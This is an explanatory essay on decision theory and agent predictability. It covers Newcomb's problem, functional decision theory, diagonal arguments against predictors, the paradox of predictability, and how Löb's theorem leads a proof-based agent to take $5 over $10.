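# When it is useful for an agent not to know what it will choose: unpredictability, self-prediction and manipulation

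## What does it mean for an agent to be unpredictable to another, or to itself?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose what to do. An agent is anything that takes in information and picks an action, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Most of the theory concerns what the agent knows about the world, but a smaller part concerns what others or the agent itself know about the agent. This knowledge starts to matter when somebody acts on a guess about what the agent will do, or when the agent reasons from a guess about itself. For example, a seller who can tell how much a buyer will eventually pay has little reason to ask for less.

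Being unpredictable to others is different from being uncertain about oneself. A woman who has secretly made a decision knows what she will choose, but her neighbours don't. A man who is still deciding what to order may not know that he will choose the fish, even if everyone else at the table does.

The simplest agent is one whose choices come from a fixed computation, its decision procedure. The procedure takes the agent's information as input and returns an action. The agent is deterministic because the same input always produces the same action. A predictor is any process that tries to state the action before the agent takes it, such as a rival, a computer simulation, or part of the agent's own reasoning. A deterministic agent can still be unpredictable, because its action can already be determined without anyone knowing what it will be.

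### Logical uncertainty

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) describes a computer with one input wire and one output wire. Someone who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss they did not see, or they may know the input but not have worked out what the program does with it, for example if it computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even. They have to look at the coin to resolve the first uncertainty, but with enough time they can resolve the second by calculation, without any new information from outside.

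Doubt about the coin is empirical uncertainty, while doubt about the digit is logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what a known computation will return. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, defines logical uncertainty slightly more broadly as uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this second kind of doubt. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. That is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. The ideal textbook reasoner is certain of every mathematical truth, so it could never wonder what a known program will do, including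 its own.

Real reasoners can be uncertain about facts that are already determined, and some ways of handling that uncertainty are better than others. Someone without a quick way to compute a distant digit of π can sensibly give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%, but has no reason to be nearly sure of a 9. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that arrives at sensible probabilities of this kind and improves them over time, though they call it "ultimately impractical". A deterministic agent's action is like the digit, because a predictor can have the agent's whole program and all of its inputs and still not know what it will do.

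### Newcomb's problem, and three ways of choosing

The best-known case of an agent that faces a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed in print in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe it in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent stands before a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor with a record of 99% correct predictions put the million in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The predictor has since left, so the contents can no longer change.

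| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the best causal effects. Taking the second box cannot make the million vanish, and it adds $1,000 in either column of the table, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the action that would be the best news to learn it had taken. If it learned that it had left box A behind, there would be a 99% probability that the other box held the million, for an expected $990,000. If it learned that it had taken both boxes, its expected payoff would be 1% of $1,001,000 plus 99% of $1,000, or $11,000, so it takes only one box.

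Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses the output that would be best if its decision procedure gave that output everywhere it is run or modelled. Two working calculators will give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, explains that copies of one mathematical function agree for logical rather than causal reasons. A good enough predictor is related to the agent in the same way. In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent therefore rules out the case in which it takes both boxes but the predictor has foreseen it taking one, and so it takes one box.

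The rule requires an FDT agent to imagine what would follow if its decision function returned an output that it cannot return. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such impossibilities, and they regard this gap as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT.

### A definition and its four cases

All three of these agents are playing against something that can predict them. *Logical Uncertainty and Functional Decision Theory* (swordsintoploughshares, 2018) tentatively proposes that, for deterministic agents, B is autonomous with respect to A if A cannot predict B. The proposal was posted on LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and artificial intelligence. It makes autonomy a relation with a direction, like "taller than", so we can only ask whether B is autonomous with respect to a particular agent.

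Two agents can each be autonomous with respect to the other, as the post says human beings are. It is also possible that neither is, and the post's example is two trivial agents that are transparent to each other because there is so little in either to predict. This example doesn't quite work, because a program that consists of the single instruction "go left" is easy to predict but predicts nothing. Two such programs are transparent to an onlooker but not to each other. For mutual transparency, each agent must be complex enough to predict the other and simple enough for the other to predict.

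The post uses Newcomb's problem as its example of asymmetry: the predictor can foresee the agent's choice, while the agent cannot tell what the predictor has done. This is true when the agent walks up to the boxes, but the asymmetry shrinks as the agent reasons about what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an FDT agent, Fiona, facing the problem. Once Fiona has followed her own argument for taking only box B, she is nearly certain that she will do so, and therefore 99% certain that the box is full. Her ignorance about the predictor came almost entirely from ignorance about her own choice, so predicting that choice removes most of it and leaves the predictor only the advantage of having known earlier.

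A and B can also be the same agent. An agent is autonomous with respect to itself if it cannot work out its own action before its decision procedure has finished, and self-transparent if it can. According to the post, people are autonomous in this sense. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, describes this as the familiar experience of not knowing one's decision until one has thought it through, and argues that it would be just as familiar to a wholly mechanical decider.

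swordsintoploughshares says of the FDT agent, too, that it does not know its decision until it has completed the process of deciding. This sits awkwardly with Fiona, who is nearly certain of hers. Perhaps the two accounts describe different moments. If Fiona learns what she will do by going through the comparison of the two options, then she has simply decided, and her certainty is the ordinary certainty of someone who has made a choice. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write that FDT agents "obviously" take one box, and an agent that knew this general fact about its own kind could apply it to itself before comparing anything. It would be self-transparent, and on their account it would still choose well, because being sure of its action does not stop it from imagining the alternative. So the post's picture of the FDT agent, as one that must be in the dark about itself, does not come from the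 theory's inventors.

### What "cannot predict" depends on

The definition depends on the words "cannot predict", which leave a lot open. Suppose a program has to go left or right. It starts from a given number, squares it, divides by a fixed number N and keeps the remainder. It then does the same to the remainder, and so on, for a million steps, each step being one squaring and its division. If the last remainder is even, the program goes left, and if it is odd, the program goes right. N has about a hundred digits and is the product of two large primes known only to the programmer.

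A predictor that has the program's code and starting number but can take only a thousand steps gets through a thousandth of the calculation. As far as anyone knows, it can't use the remainder it has reached to predict the last one, so it can only guess, and it will be right about half the time. The program is autonomous with respect to this predictor. A predictor that can take ten million steps can run a copy of the program to the end, even if it takes several steps to copy each of the program's, and it will be right every time.

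A predictor's success also depends on what it knows, because information can substitute for some computing time, and sometimes for nearly all of it. If the thousand-step predictor knows the two primes, it can use a shortcut that replaces the million squarings with fewer than a thousand multiplications, and it then predicts as well as the strong predictor. Even a predictor without the code can succeed if it has watched a single run and the program starts from the same number the next day. The program will do the same thing again, so the predictor only needs to remember what it saw.

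A program can take many steps and still be easy to predict. If it adds 3 to a running total a million times, for example, anyone can multiply instead. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture but have not proved that for most programs, a general-purpose computer can find the output only through some form of step-by-step imitation. They allow for exceptions like this one, where a program has obvious inefficiencies that a simulator can skip.

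A correct prediction can still come too late to be useful. Suppose that the squaring program and the ten-million-step predictor both run at a million steps a second, and that the predictor takes five steps to simulate each step of the program. The program acts after one second, but the predictor needs five seconds to reach its answer. That is too late unless the predictor starts more than four seconds before the program or runs on a fast enough machine. Lloyd proved a related theorem, that any general method of predicting what time-limited deciders will decide must, for some of them, take longer than the deciders' own time limit. The theorem guarantees this only for some decisions, so any particular agent may still be predictable in time.

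People disagree about whether a prediction counts if it arrives after the act, and the answer depends on what the notion of prediction is for. Krumm and Müller imagine that someone scans the apartment of a cook, John, in perfect detail one evening. A computer locked in a safe then simulates John to work out what he will make for breakfast. They argue that the result must have the same bearing on John's free will whether the computer finishes before or after he starts cooking. They think the relevant question is whether the simulation had to reproduce John's thoughts and feelings to get the breakfast right. That seems a fair argument about free will, but it does not carry over to Newcomb's problem, where the predictor has to fill a box or leave it empty before the agent acts, or to any other dealing in which somebody hopes to profit from the forecast. For those purposes, a computation counts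 as a prediction only if it finishes before the agent acts.

We also need to say how accurate a predictor must be. Requiring certainty would be too strict, since Newcomb's predictor is formidable even though it errs once in a hundred times. But one correct prediction isn't enough, because a "predictor" that always answers "left" is right whenever the squaring program happens to go left. For any single yes-or-no decision, either a predictor that always says "yes" or one that always says "no" will be right. A predictor therefore has to succeed over a range of cases, such as many starting numbers for the squaring program, and the choice of range matters. If a man orders coffee on 95 days in 100, always predicting "coffee" is 95% accurate and takes no insight into him, but someone who wanted to know when he will order tea would call him unpredictable.

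With these gaps filled, the definition is roughly that B is autonomous with respect to A, over a given range of situations, if A cannot predict B's action correctly more often than some chosen rate, using the information A has and the computing A can do before B acts. The post adds that A is then logically uncertain about B's actions. This is true of the thousand-step predictor, which has the code and lacks only time. But logical uncertainty doesn't fully describe the position of someone who has never seen the code, because their uncertainty is at least partly empirical. This is surely also part of why people find one another hard to predict.

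Whether an agent counts as unpredictable also depends on what abilities we grant the predictor. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) counts a system as predictable if any technology consistent with the laws of physics would let an outside observer learn enough about it, without destroying it, to forecast its behaviour. By that standard the squaring program is predictable, since someone could build a faster computer. The standard suits Aaronson's question, which is about what physics permits. But a negotiator needs to know what the other party can work out in the time available, so in that case we should consider the actual predictor and its limits.

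### The agent that tosses a coin

So far the agent has been deterministic. For agents that involve chance, swordsintoploughshares suggests that B counts as autonomous with respect to A when A has not been able to work out the probability of each of B's actions. The suggestion comes with a bracketed note that this definition needs checking and may be wrong.

The doubt is justified, as a simple example shows. Suppose B chooses between left and right by tossing a fair coin. A knows the exact distribution, half and half, so under the extended definition B is not autonomous with respect to A or anyone else who knows about the coin. Yet A will still be wrong about half of B's individual choices, whatever it predicts, which makes B as hard to predict as any agent choosing between two options can be.

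Suppose a second agent finds a distant digit of π that A has not computed. If the digit is even, the agent flips a coin that lands "left" 90% of the time, and if it is odd, one that lands "right" 90% of the time. Until A computes the digit, A's probability for "left" is half of 90% plus half of 10%, or 50%, the same as with the first agent's fair coin, so A should accept the same bets on both agents. But an hour at a computer would raise A's success rate against the second agent to 90%, while no amount of thought would raise it against the first. The extended definition correctly picks out the second agent as the one A could predict better by working more out.

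Aaronson also counts a system as predicted once an observer has well-calibrated probabilities for what it does, so the coin-tosser is predictable. Lloyd's observation that people tend to toss a coin when they cannot make a decision, and that the coin then makes it for them, gives some reason to sympathize with this view. If autonomy has something to do with an agent's own reasoning, it would be odd for an agent to gain it by leaving the choice to a coin. The post describes randomness that somebody builds into an agent as "dumb, blind" and contrasts it with the uncertainty of an agent that has not finished thinking.

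A goalkeeper who has to guess where a particular kick will go gains very little from knowing that the odds are even. Rather than look for a single definition, it seems better to say each time whether the predictor is trying to state the act or the odds. If the predictor is trying to state the act, an agent that chooses by tossing a coin is autonomous with respect to everyone who cannot foresee the coin, but if the predictor is trying to state the odds, the agent is not autonomous with respect to anyone who knows its method. For a deterministic agent this distinction makes no difference, because all of the probability lies on one action and anyone who knows the odds therefore knows the act.

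### What the definition does not cover, and two claims

"Autonomy" usually means self-government, or living by principles that one endorses as one's own. The relation defined here doesn't show whether an agent has autonomy in that sense. A thoroughly honest woman who finds a wallet governs herself even though she is easy to predict, while a man in the grip of a compulsion may lack self-government and still surprise everyone, including himself. The relation can also disappear without any change in the agent. The squaring program loses its autonomy when a rival buys a faster computer, but self-government doesn't depend on what computers others can buy. Similar caution applies to free will. Krumm and Müller report the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord's objection to explaining freedom by the difficulty of prediction: if a will appears to be free, it does not follow that it is.

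The definition is useful because swordsintoploughshares builds two claims on it. The first claim is that self-transparency harms an agent. As background, *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that can know its own behaviour has trouble reasoning about what would happen if it behaved differently. In the five-and-ten problem, this trouble leads an agent to take a $5 bill when it could have had a $10 bill. The second claim is that uncertainty about its own choice protects an agent, particularly against people who would exploit it by predicting what it will do.

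The post argues for neither claim at length, and its author calls the whole thing "mere intuition". In a comment, Chris_Leong called the claim about harm suspicious and asked why agents couldn't ignore this information, as they can ignore useless information in other situations. He conceded that he had no solid argument. His question is still a good one, because if an agent can set its self-knowledge aside when it compares its options, the harm comes from how it uses the knowledge, not from having it. The claim about protection would need separate support, because even if an agent chooses badly when it foresees its own choice, not foreseeing it might not make the agent any safer from a blackmailer.

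## Can a deterministic agent be unpredictable in principle?

The squaring program is unpredictable only to a predictor that lacks time or information, and a faster computer removes the difficulty. A more ambitious idea is a deterministic agent that stays unpredictable however good the predictor becomes. A simple way to try to build one is to have the agent find out what the predictor expects and do something else.

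### Doing the opposite

*Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2012) takes this construction from the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can solve it for every case. If some universal predictor could, a programmer could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code, then runs forever if the prediction is "it stops" and stops if the prediction is "it runs forever". The predictor would be wrong about this program, so it would not be universal.

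The same trick works on choices. Suppose that a predictor takes the code of any agent and returns "left" or "right" within a thousand steps. An agent can defeat it like this:

1. The agent runs a copy of the predictor on the agent's own code.
2. It reads the copy's answer.
3. If the answer is "left" it goes right, and if the answer is "right" it goes left.

This is a diagonal step, and an agent that takes it is still deterministic. If copying the first predictor takes five steps for each step of the original, the agent acts after about 5,000 steps. A second predictor that can take 50,000 steps can run the whole agent, including its copy of the first predictor, and predict its choice correctly. A programmer could write a new agent that copies the second predictor, but then a third predictor could run that agent. So no single agent defeats all of these predictors, even though for each one there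 is an agent that defeats it.

Vladimir_Nesov states that for the trick to work, the agent must know how the predictor works and what it knows, and must have enough computing power to anticipate its conclusion. Otherwise somebody has to tell the agent the prediction. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how an agent would know which parts of the world are opponents that it should make itself unpredictable to. The reply was that the post does not offer a complete decision algorithm.

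The predictor doesn't have to end up with a false prediction, because it may make none. Suppose that it answers only if it finds a proof within a thousand steps, and that the agent goes left if no answer comes. If the predictor proved that the agent goes left, the agent would go right, and the predictor would have proved something false. So if its rules of proof are sound, it finds no such proof and stays silent, and the agent goes left. An onlooker who trusts the rules can work this out in a paragraph, although the predictor could not do so in its thousand steps. (When an agent aims the diagonal step at its own reasoning, it is called the chicken rule.)

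### The paradox of predictability

Philosophers had been arguing about similar cases since 1950, when Karl Popper claimed that there are limits to how well a predictor can foresee its own future. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reviews his arguments. Two of them are that a physical machine cannot fully describe its own act of describing, and that it cannot hold enough information about itself to make an accurate forecast. Another draws on Kurt Gödel's theorems about what a formal system can't prove. Popper suggested that a computer could not predict whether it would later be able to settle a question about whether the information it then held was consistent. Rummens and Cuypers reply that an engineer could build the computer to answer every mathematical question with an error message, which would be perfectly predictable.

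From 1960, Donald MacKay argued that a choice is logically indeterminate until the person makes it, even if the brain is deterministic. He counted a prediction as true only if it would hold whether or not the person heard it or believed it. Suppose that a neuroscientist secretly writes down that Anna will order tea, and she does, but she would have ordered coffee if she had read the note. By MacKay's standard the note was not true. Rummens and Cuypers find this implausible, because it requires a future event not to depend on earlier events that help to cause it. They seem to be right, since Anna did order tea. MacKay's case does show that a forecast can be correct only if a particular person doesn't read it.

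*An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes an agent that wants to defy predictions. It has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, so it can work out the prediction without being told and do the opposite. Scriven concluded that nobody could rationally predict its choice. According to Lewis and Richardson's summary, the claim applies to a person or a suitable robot and doesn't depend on indeterminism in physics or gaps in the predictor's knowledge.

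In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that the predictor and the agent cannot both have time to finish their calculations. Suppose that each works by running through the other's whole calculation. Each calculation would then contain the other and have to be longer than it, which is impossible. Either could finish if the other's calculation had a fixed length, but this is easily mistaken for the claim that both could finish together.

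Rummens and Cuypers think that the predictor's speed doesn't matter. In their version, the predictor has to write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper at a set time. The agent reads the slip and then chooses the other number. If P is the prediction and A is the action, the predictor needs P = A, but the agent ensures that A = not-P. The predictor would have to solve P = not-P, which has no solution, so more knowledge or faster calculation would not help. The agent doesn't need free will or even intelligence, because a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 would do.

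The two sides are discussing different agents. The objection about time is a good one against Scriven, because an agent that has to calculate the prediction needs more computing power than the predictor. But an agent that is simply given the prediction needs almost no computing power. In *The Paradox of Predictability*, Ismael (2016) asks readers to imagine being told what they will do by someone who claims complete knowledge of the laws and initial conditions of the universe. Ismael thinks most people would say that they could make it their policy to do otherwise, and that nothing would stop them.

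### Knowing the answer without being able to announce it

Someone can know what the defiant agent will do, even though it defies the prediction it is shown. Suppose that the predictor writes 0 whenever it can't find a solution. The agent will then choose 1, and as Rummens and Cuypers point out, everyone can know this, including the predictor. But the predictor can't write down what it knows, because if it wrote 1, the agent would choose 0.

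They explain this by distinguishing an external predictor, which is outside the universe, from an embedded predictor, which is part of it. In a deterministic universe, the initial state and the laws fix both P and A. An external predictor can add its own prediction, P*, and set it equal to A. An embedded predictor has no extra variable to set, because its prediction is P itself, a physical event that is already fixed. Requiring P = A therefore adds a third equation in two unknowns, which may have no solution.

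The predictor's location matters less than whether it reveals its prediction. Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that an embedded predictor can physically store a correct prediction in its own memory. The problem arises when the predictor reveals it. He also grants that the idea of a predictor outside the universe is poorly defined and that there is probably good reason to drop it. We don't need one, because an ordinary predictor in the next room is enough if the agent never learns what it predicted.

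Many agents can hear a prediction without making it false. If there are two options and the agent's response depends only on what it hears, it can respond in four ways:

| Kind of agent | If told "left" | If told "right" | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | left | left | "left" |
| Always goes right | right | right | "right" |
| Complies | left | right | either |
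| Defies | right | left | neither |

Rummens and Cuypers treat the compliant agent as an exception and expect that there will generally be no correct announcement when the action depends on the prediction. The table doesn't support this, even if we leave aside the two agents that ignore what they hear. With more options, the share of possible patterns that make every announcement false changes, but it always stays below 37%. Real agents are not drawn at random from these patterns. People may comply with one forecast and defy the next, and Rummens and Cuypers suggest that someone might turn defiant on discovering that the predictor meant to manipulate them.

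*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues that the paradox has no implications for whether deterministic systems are predictable. That seems correct if predicting an action means working out what it will be. But a predictor often has to make its forecast visible to the agent, and a defiant agent can then act contrary to any forecast it sees.

### Machines that predict each other

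In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) proves that some limits on prediction hold however fast the predictor is and whatever the laws of physics are. He defines an inference device as having a setup, which includes the question and any information supplied, and a conclusion, which is "yes" or "no". The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees that the device correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. To infer whether a lamp is on, for example, a device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Is it on?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Is it off?".

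No device can infer its own conclusion, because it would have to correctly answer the question "Is your answer to this question no?" In Wolpert's physical version, a computer must predict at noon whether the universe will be outside a certain set of states at one o'clock, by showing "yes" or "no" on its screen. The set contains every state that the laws of physics could produce at one o'clock from a universe in which the screen shows "yes" at noon. The universe will therefore be inside the set if the screen shows "yes" and outside it if the screen shows "no", so the computer is wrong either way, even if somebody had programmed the correct answer into it.

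Two devices can't infer each other if any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If device A infers device B, A has a setup in which its conclusion always matches B's. If B also infers A, B has a setup in which its conclusion is always the opposite of A's, since it must be able to answer "Is A's conclusion no?" These two setups can occur together, but then the conclusions would have to both match and differ, which is impossible.

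This limits how transparent two agents can be guaranteed to be to each other, but two old friends may still predict each other correctly most of the time. The condition about setups also matters, since Wolpert notes that devices whose setups constrain each other can sometimes infer each other. He also proves that for any quantity, some device infers it. So although the theorems rule out a device that infers everything, they don't identify any action that every device must fail to infer.

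### The cost of a general method

Lloyd's theorem about time-limited deciders is a similar result, and its proof shows where the word "diagonal" comes from. The proof uses a table with a row for every decider and a column for every yes-or-no problem. Each decider has a time limit, and failing to answer in time counts as "no". The deciders and problems are numbered, so the diagonal of the table shows each decider's answer to the problem with its own number. If some method could fill in any entry within the time limit, a new decider could use it to look up each diagonal entry and give the opposite answer, also within the limit. The new decider would have its own row in the table, so its answer to the problem with its own number would have to be the opposite of itself. This is impossible, so no such method exists.

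Without a time limit, no program can fill in the whole table, because some deciders never answer and, by the halting problem, no program can always tell which ones. With a limit, a predictor can fill in any entry by running the decider until it answers or its time is up. Lloyd reports that for the diagonal entries, time on the order of the square of the limit is enough. For deciders limited to a million steps, that is on the order of a trillion steps. Such a predictor can predict even the defiant agent, if we treat each announcement as a separate problem. It can work out that the agent goes right when told "left" and left when told "right", but it can't find an announcement that comes true.

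Lloyd sometimes claims more than his theorem shows, as when he writes that anyone who wants to know a decision must put in at least as much effort as the decider did. The shortcut for the squaring program is a counterexample. Another is that his wife knew all along what he would order at a restaurant in Santa Fe, though for years he studied the menu before choosing the half plate of chile rellenos.

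### Players who learn from each other's moves

Prediction can also fail among agents that don't simulate each other or try to be contrary. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, consider games in which perfectly rational players don't know each other's payoffs. Each player predicts what the opponent will do and chooses the best response to it. But the opponent learns from seeing this action and may behave differently in the next round, making the prediction wrong.

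In some games no learning rule lets the players escape this loop. Foster and Young show that, for a positive fraction of the time, the predicted probability of some action in the next round differs substantially from the actual probability. The players are trying to predict probabilities rather than the actions themselves, so the failure goes beyond the usual difficulty of guessing what a randomising opponent will do.

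The result depends on the players knowing nothing about each other except their observed actions. It applies only to certain games and doesn't cover a predictor who knows everyone's payoffs. It is better evidence about why people in real conflicts misjudge each other than about whether a deterministic agent could be unpredictable in principle.

### Does autonomy imply undecidability?

Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes the much stronger claim that for any truly autonomous system, some questions about its future behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no single program answers all of them correctly. Azadi defines an autonomous agent as one that has internal states that depend on more than its immediate input, generates actions partly from its own internal logic, and reads from and writes to its environment.

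The proof again uses the halting problem. Azadi argues that such an agent can simulate any computer program, using the environment as its memory. If an algorithm could predict, for every starting state, whether the agent would ever reach a state that represents halting, it could solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so no such predictor exists.

Even if we accept the proof, it doesn't make any particular choice unpredictable. The undecidable question covers infinitely many starting states and asks whether something will ever happen. Undecidability doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) makes the general point that for any single output value, some program trivially computes it by printing it and stopping. That doesn't help someone who doesn't know which value to print, but a predictor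 with the agent's code and input can find out by running the code. If the agent has to choose by Friday, the predictor only needs to simulate it up to Friday. Azadi acknowledges that his framework often assumes unlimited computing resources, which real systems don't have.

The proof also has a gap. To get from his three conditions to universal computation, Azadi assigns the agent the states and rules it would need. This shows that somebody could build an autonomous agent capable of universal computation, but not that every autonomous agent is capable of it. A coffee machine that gives away every tenth cup seems to meet all three conditions, since it keeps a count of cups sold, responds differently to the same button depending on the count, and takes in coins and puts out coffee. Yet it needs only ten internal states, and anyone can predict its behavior indefinitely.

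He goes on to argue that undecidability leads to computational irreducibility, which means that no shortcut gets to the result faster than running the process. His formal definition requires the shortest program that produces the output from the input to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. A long deterministic process can't meet this requirement. The squaring program, for example, takes a million steps, but its few lines of code are enough to produce the output from the input. He confuses the length of a program with the time it takes to run, and only the running time makes the squaring program hard to predict.

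### Keeping the prediction hidden

None of these results shows that a particular deterministic agent can escape every predictor. If the agent acts by a deadline, a predictor with the agent's code and inputs and a fast enough computer can run it ahead of time and predict its choice correctly, as long as the agent neither hears the prediction nor can work it out. The predictor isn't guaranteed to succeed against every agent, because some agents may be able to simulate it.

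Rummens observes that when a predictor uses its prediction in dealing with an agent, the agent may be able to discover the prediction from what the predictor does. In Newcomb's problem, if box B were transparent, a defiant agent could take both boxes on seeing the million and take only box B on seeing it empty. The predictor would be wrong in both cases, though the agent would get nothing in the second. An opaque box prevents this, unless the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor and work out what is inside.

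## How does foreseeing its own action make a reasoning agent choose badly?

An agent can also predict its own action. If it reasons by proving theorems about a world that includes it, some of the theorems it can prove are about what it will do. In the five-and-ten problem, such a theorem leads an agent to take the $5 instead of the $10, even though the agent makes no logical mistakes.

### An agent that looks for proofs

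*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) treats the universe as a computer program, U, that contains the agent as a smaller program, A. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT.) U runs A to get an action, then returns a number, which is the agent's payoff. The agent has the source code of both programs, so it isn't missing any facts about its situation.

The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A returns action a, then U returns u". Once it has proved one for each action, it takes the action with the highest u. The proofs use a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can describe programs because every program can be encoded as a number. A search for a proof that doesn't exist might never end, so Slepnev gives the agent an oracle, an imaginary device that immediately determines whether a statement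 is provable.

In Newcomb's problem, the universe program U runs the agent A twice, once to fill box B and once to see which boxes the agent takes. Whatever A's code is, it follows from U's code that U returns $1,000,000 if A takes only box B and $1,000 if A takes both. An agent that proves both statements and compares the payoffs takes only box B. It doesn't need to be told that the predictor runs a copy of it, because the proofs cover every place where U runs A.

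Slepnev's agent also has a preliminary step, the chicken rule, which keeps it from proving too early what it will do. Without this step, an agent can choose badly.

### When the "if" part is false

In logic, "if P, then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. It is therefore true whenever P, the antecedent, is false, so "If 7 is even, then Paris is in Peru" counts as true. This causes mathematicians no trouble, because nobody can use that statement to conclude that Paris is in Peru without first showing that 7 is even.

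In classical logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. This matters especially to an agent that compares actions, because it will take only one of them. If it takes the $5, then "if it takes the $10, it gets $10" is true, but so is "if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". Slepnev gives the example that a different choice would have made Santa appear. A statement like this, which is true only because the agent does not take the action, is called a spurious counterfactual.

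The same problem arises with proofs, because once a system proves that an agent does not take some action, it can prove any payoff at all for that action. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives the example of a procedure that evaluates the options of a program that always outputs "Low". "High" would yield 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. The procedure starts with the best payoff and looks for an option that provably leads to it. Since the program provably never outputs "Medium", the system proves that "Medium" would yield 3, and the procedure may name "Medium" as the best option.

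Because of Löb's theorem, an agent can be misled in this way about its own choice, even before it has chosen. Without the theorem, it would seem to have to prove that it won't take the $10 before it could prove that taking the $10 pays nothing.

### Löb's theorem

According to this theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. In symbols, with □P for "P is provable":

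□(□P → P) → □P

A consistent system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This is surprising because the statement seems to express only modest trust in the system's proofs, so we would expect the system to be able to prove it for any sentence P, even a false one.

The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, the system can prove L and, by checking that proof, can also prove that L is provable. Together these give P. So if L is provable, P is provable too, and the system can prove this implication itself. With the added premise that if P is provable, then P is true, it follows that if L is provable, then P is true. This is equivalent to L, so the system has proved L. It can therefore also prove that L is provable, and from the two it gets P.

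*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the argument needs only self-referential sentences and three rules about provability, so it isn't specific to arithmetic. The paper also shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have the corresponding rules.

A small program illustrates the theorem. It searches all proofs up to some large length for a proof that it returns 1, and if it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and if all three searches fail, it returns 0. The program seems to have no reason to return any particular number. But if there is a short enough proof that it returns 1, then it returns 1, and a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length turns this implication into a proof that it returns 1. Cousin it concludes in *AI cooperation in practice* that the program returns 1.

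### How the agent proves that it takes the $5

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) derives the bad choice in nine lines, each provable in Peano arithmetic. Below, "A = 5" means the agent takes the $5, and "U = 5" means its payoff is 5.

1. **A = 5 → U = 5.** This follows from the code of the universe, which pays the agent the value of the bill it takes.
2. **□(A = 5 → U = 5).** Line 1 has a proof, and the system can verify this.
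3. **The agent finds the proof of "A = 5 → U = 5".**
4. **□(A = 5) → □(A = 5).** This is trivial, but it brings in the assumption that "A = 5" is provable. The next four lines follow up its consequences.
5. **□(A = 5) → □(A ≠ 10).** The agent can't take both bills.
6. **□(A = 5) → □(A = 10 → U = 0).** A false antecedent implies anything, including a payoff of 0.
7. **□(A = 5) → the agent finds the proof of "A = 10 → U = 0".**
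8. **□(A = 5) → A = 5.** On the assumption, the agent has found a payoff of 5 for the $5 and a payoff of 0 for the $10, so it takes the $5.
9. **A = 5.** This is Löb's theorem applied to line 8.

Up to line 8, the system has proved only that the agent takes the $5 if this is provable. Löb's theorem then lets the system prove, without that condition, that the agent takes the $5. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, the agent does take it.

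The reasoning is circular in one sense. The agent takes the $5 because the $10 looks worthless, and the $10 looks worthless because the agent takes the $5. But none of the statements is false, so the agent would find no error if it checked its work. *Embedded Agency* therefore describes the mistake as stable, meaning that further thought doesn't correct it.

### Why it does not also prove that it takes the $10

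The derivation seems to work just as well with the two bills swapped. If it is provable that the agent takes the $10, then it is provable that the $5 pays nothing, so the agent takes the $10, and Löb's theorem completes the proof. But if both derivations worked, Peano arithmetic would prove both that the agent takes the $5 and that it takes the $10, which is a contradiction.

The weak points are lines 3 and 7, which both rely on the step from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds it". The system may be able to prove several payoffs for one action, and the agent keeps the first it finds. Under the assumption in line 4, both "A = 10 → U = 10" and "A = 10 → U = 0" are provable, so line 7 holds only if the agent would find the payoff of 0 first. Similarly, line 3 holds only if the first payoff the agent finds for taking the $5 is 5.

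The swapped derivation needs the opposite search order. The agent would have to reach a payoff of 0 for the $5 before a payoff of 5, and a payoff of 10 for the $10 before a payoff of 0. An agent whose search fits the first derivation therefore can't complete the swapped one.

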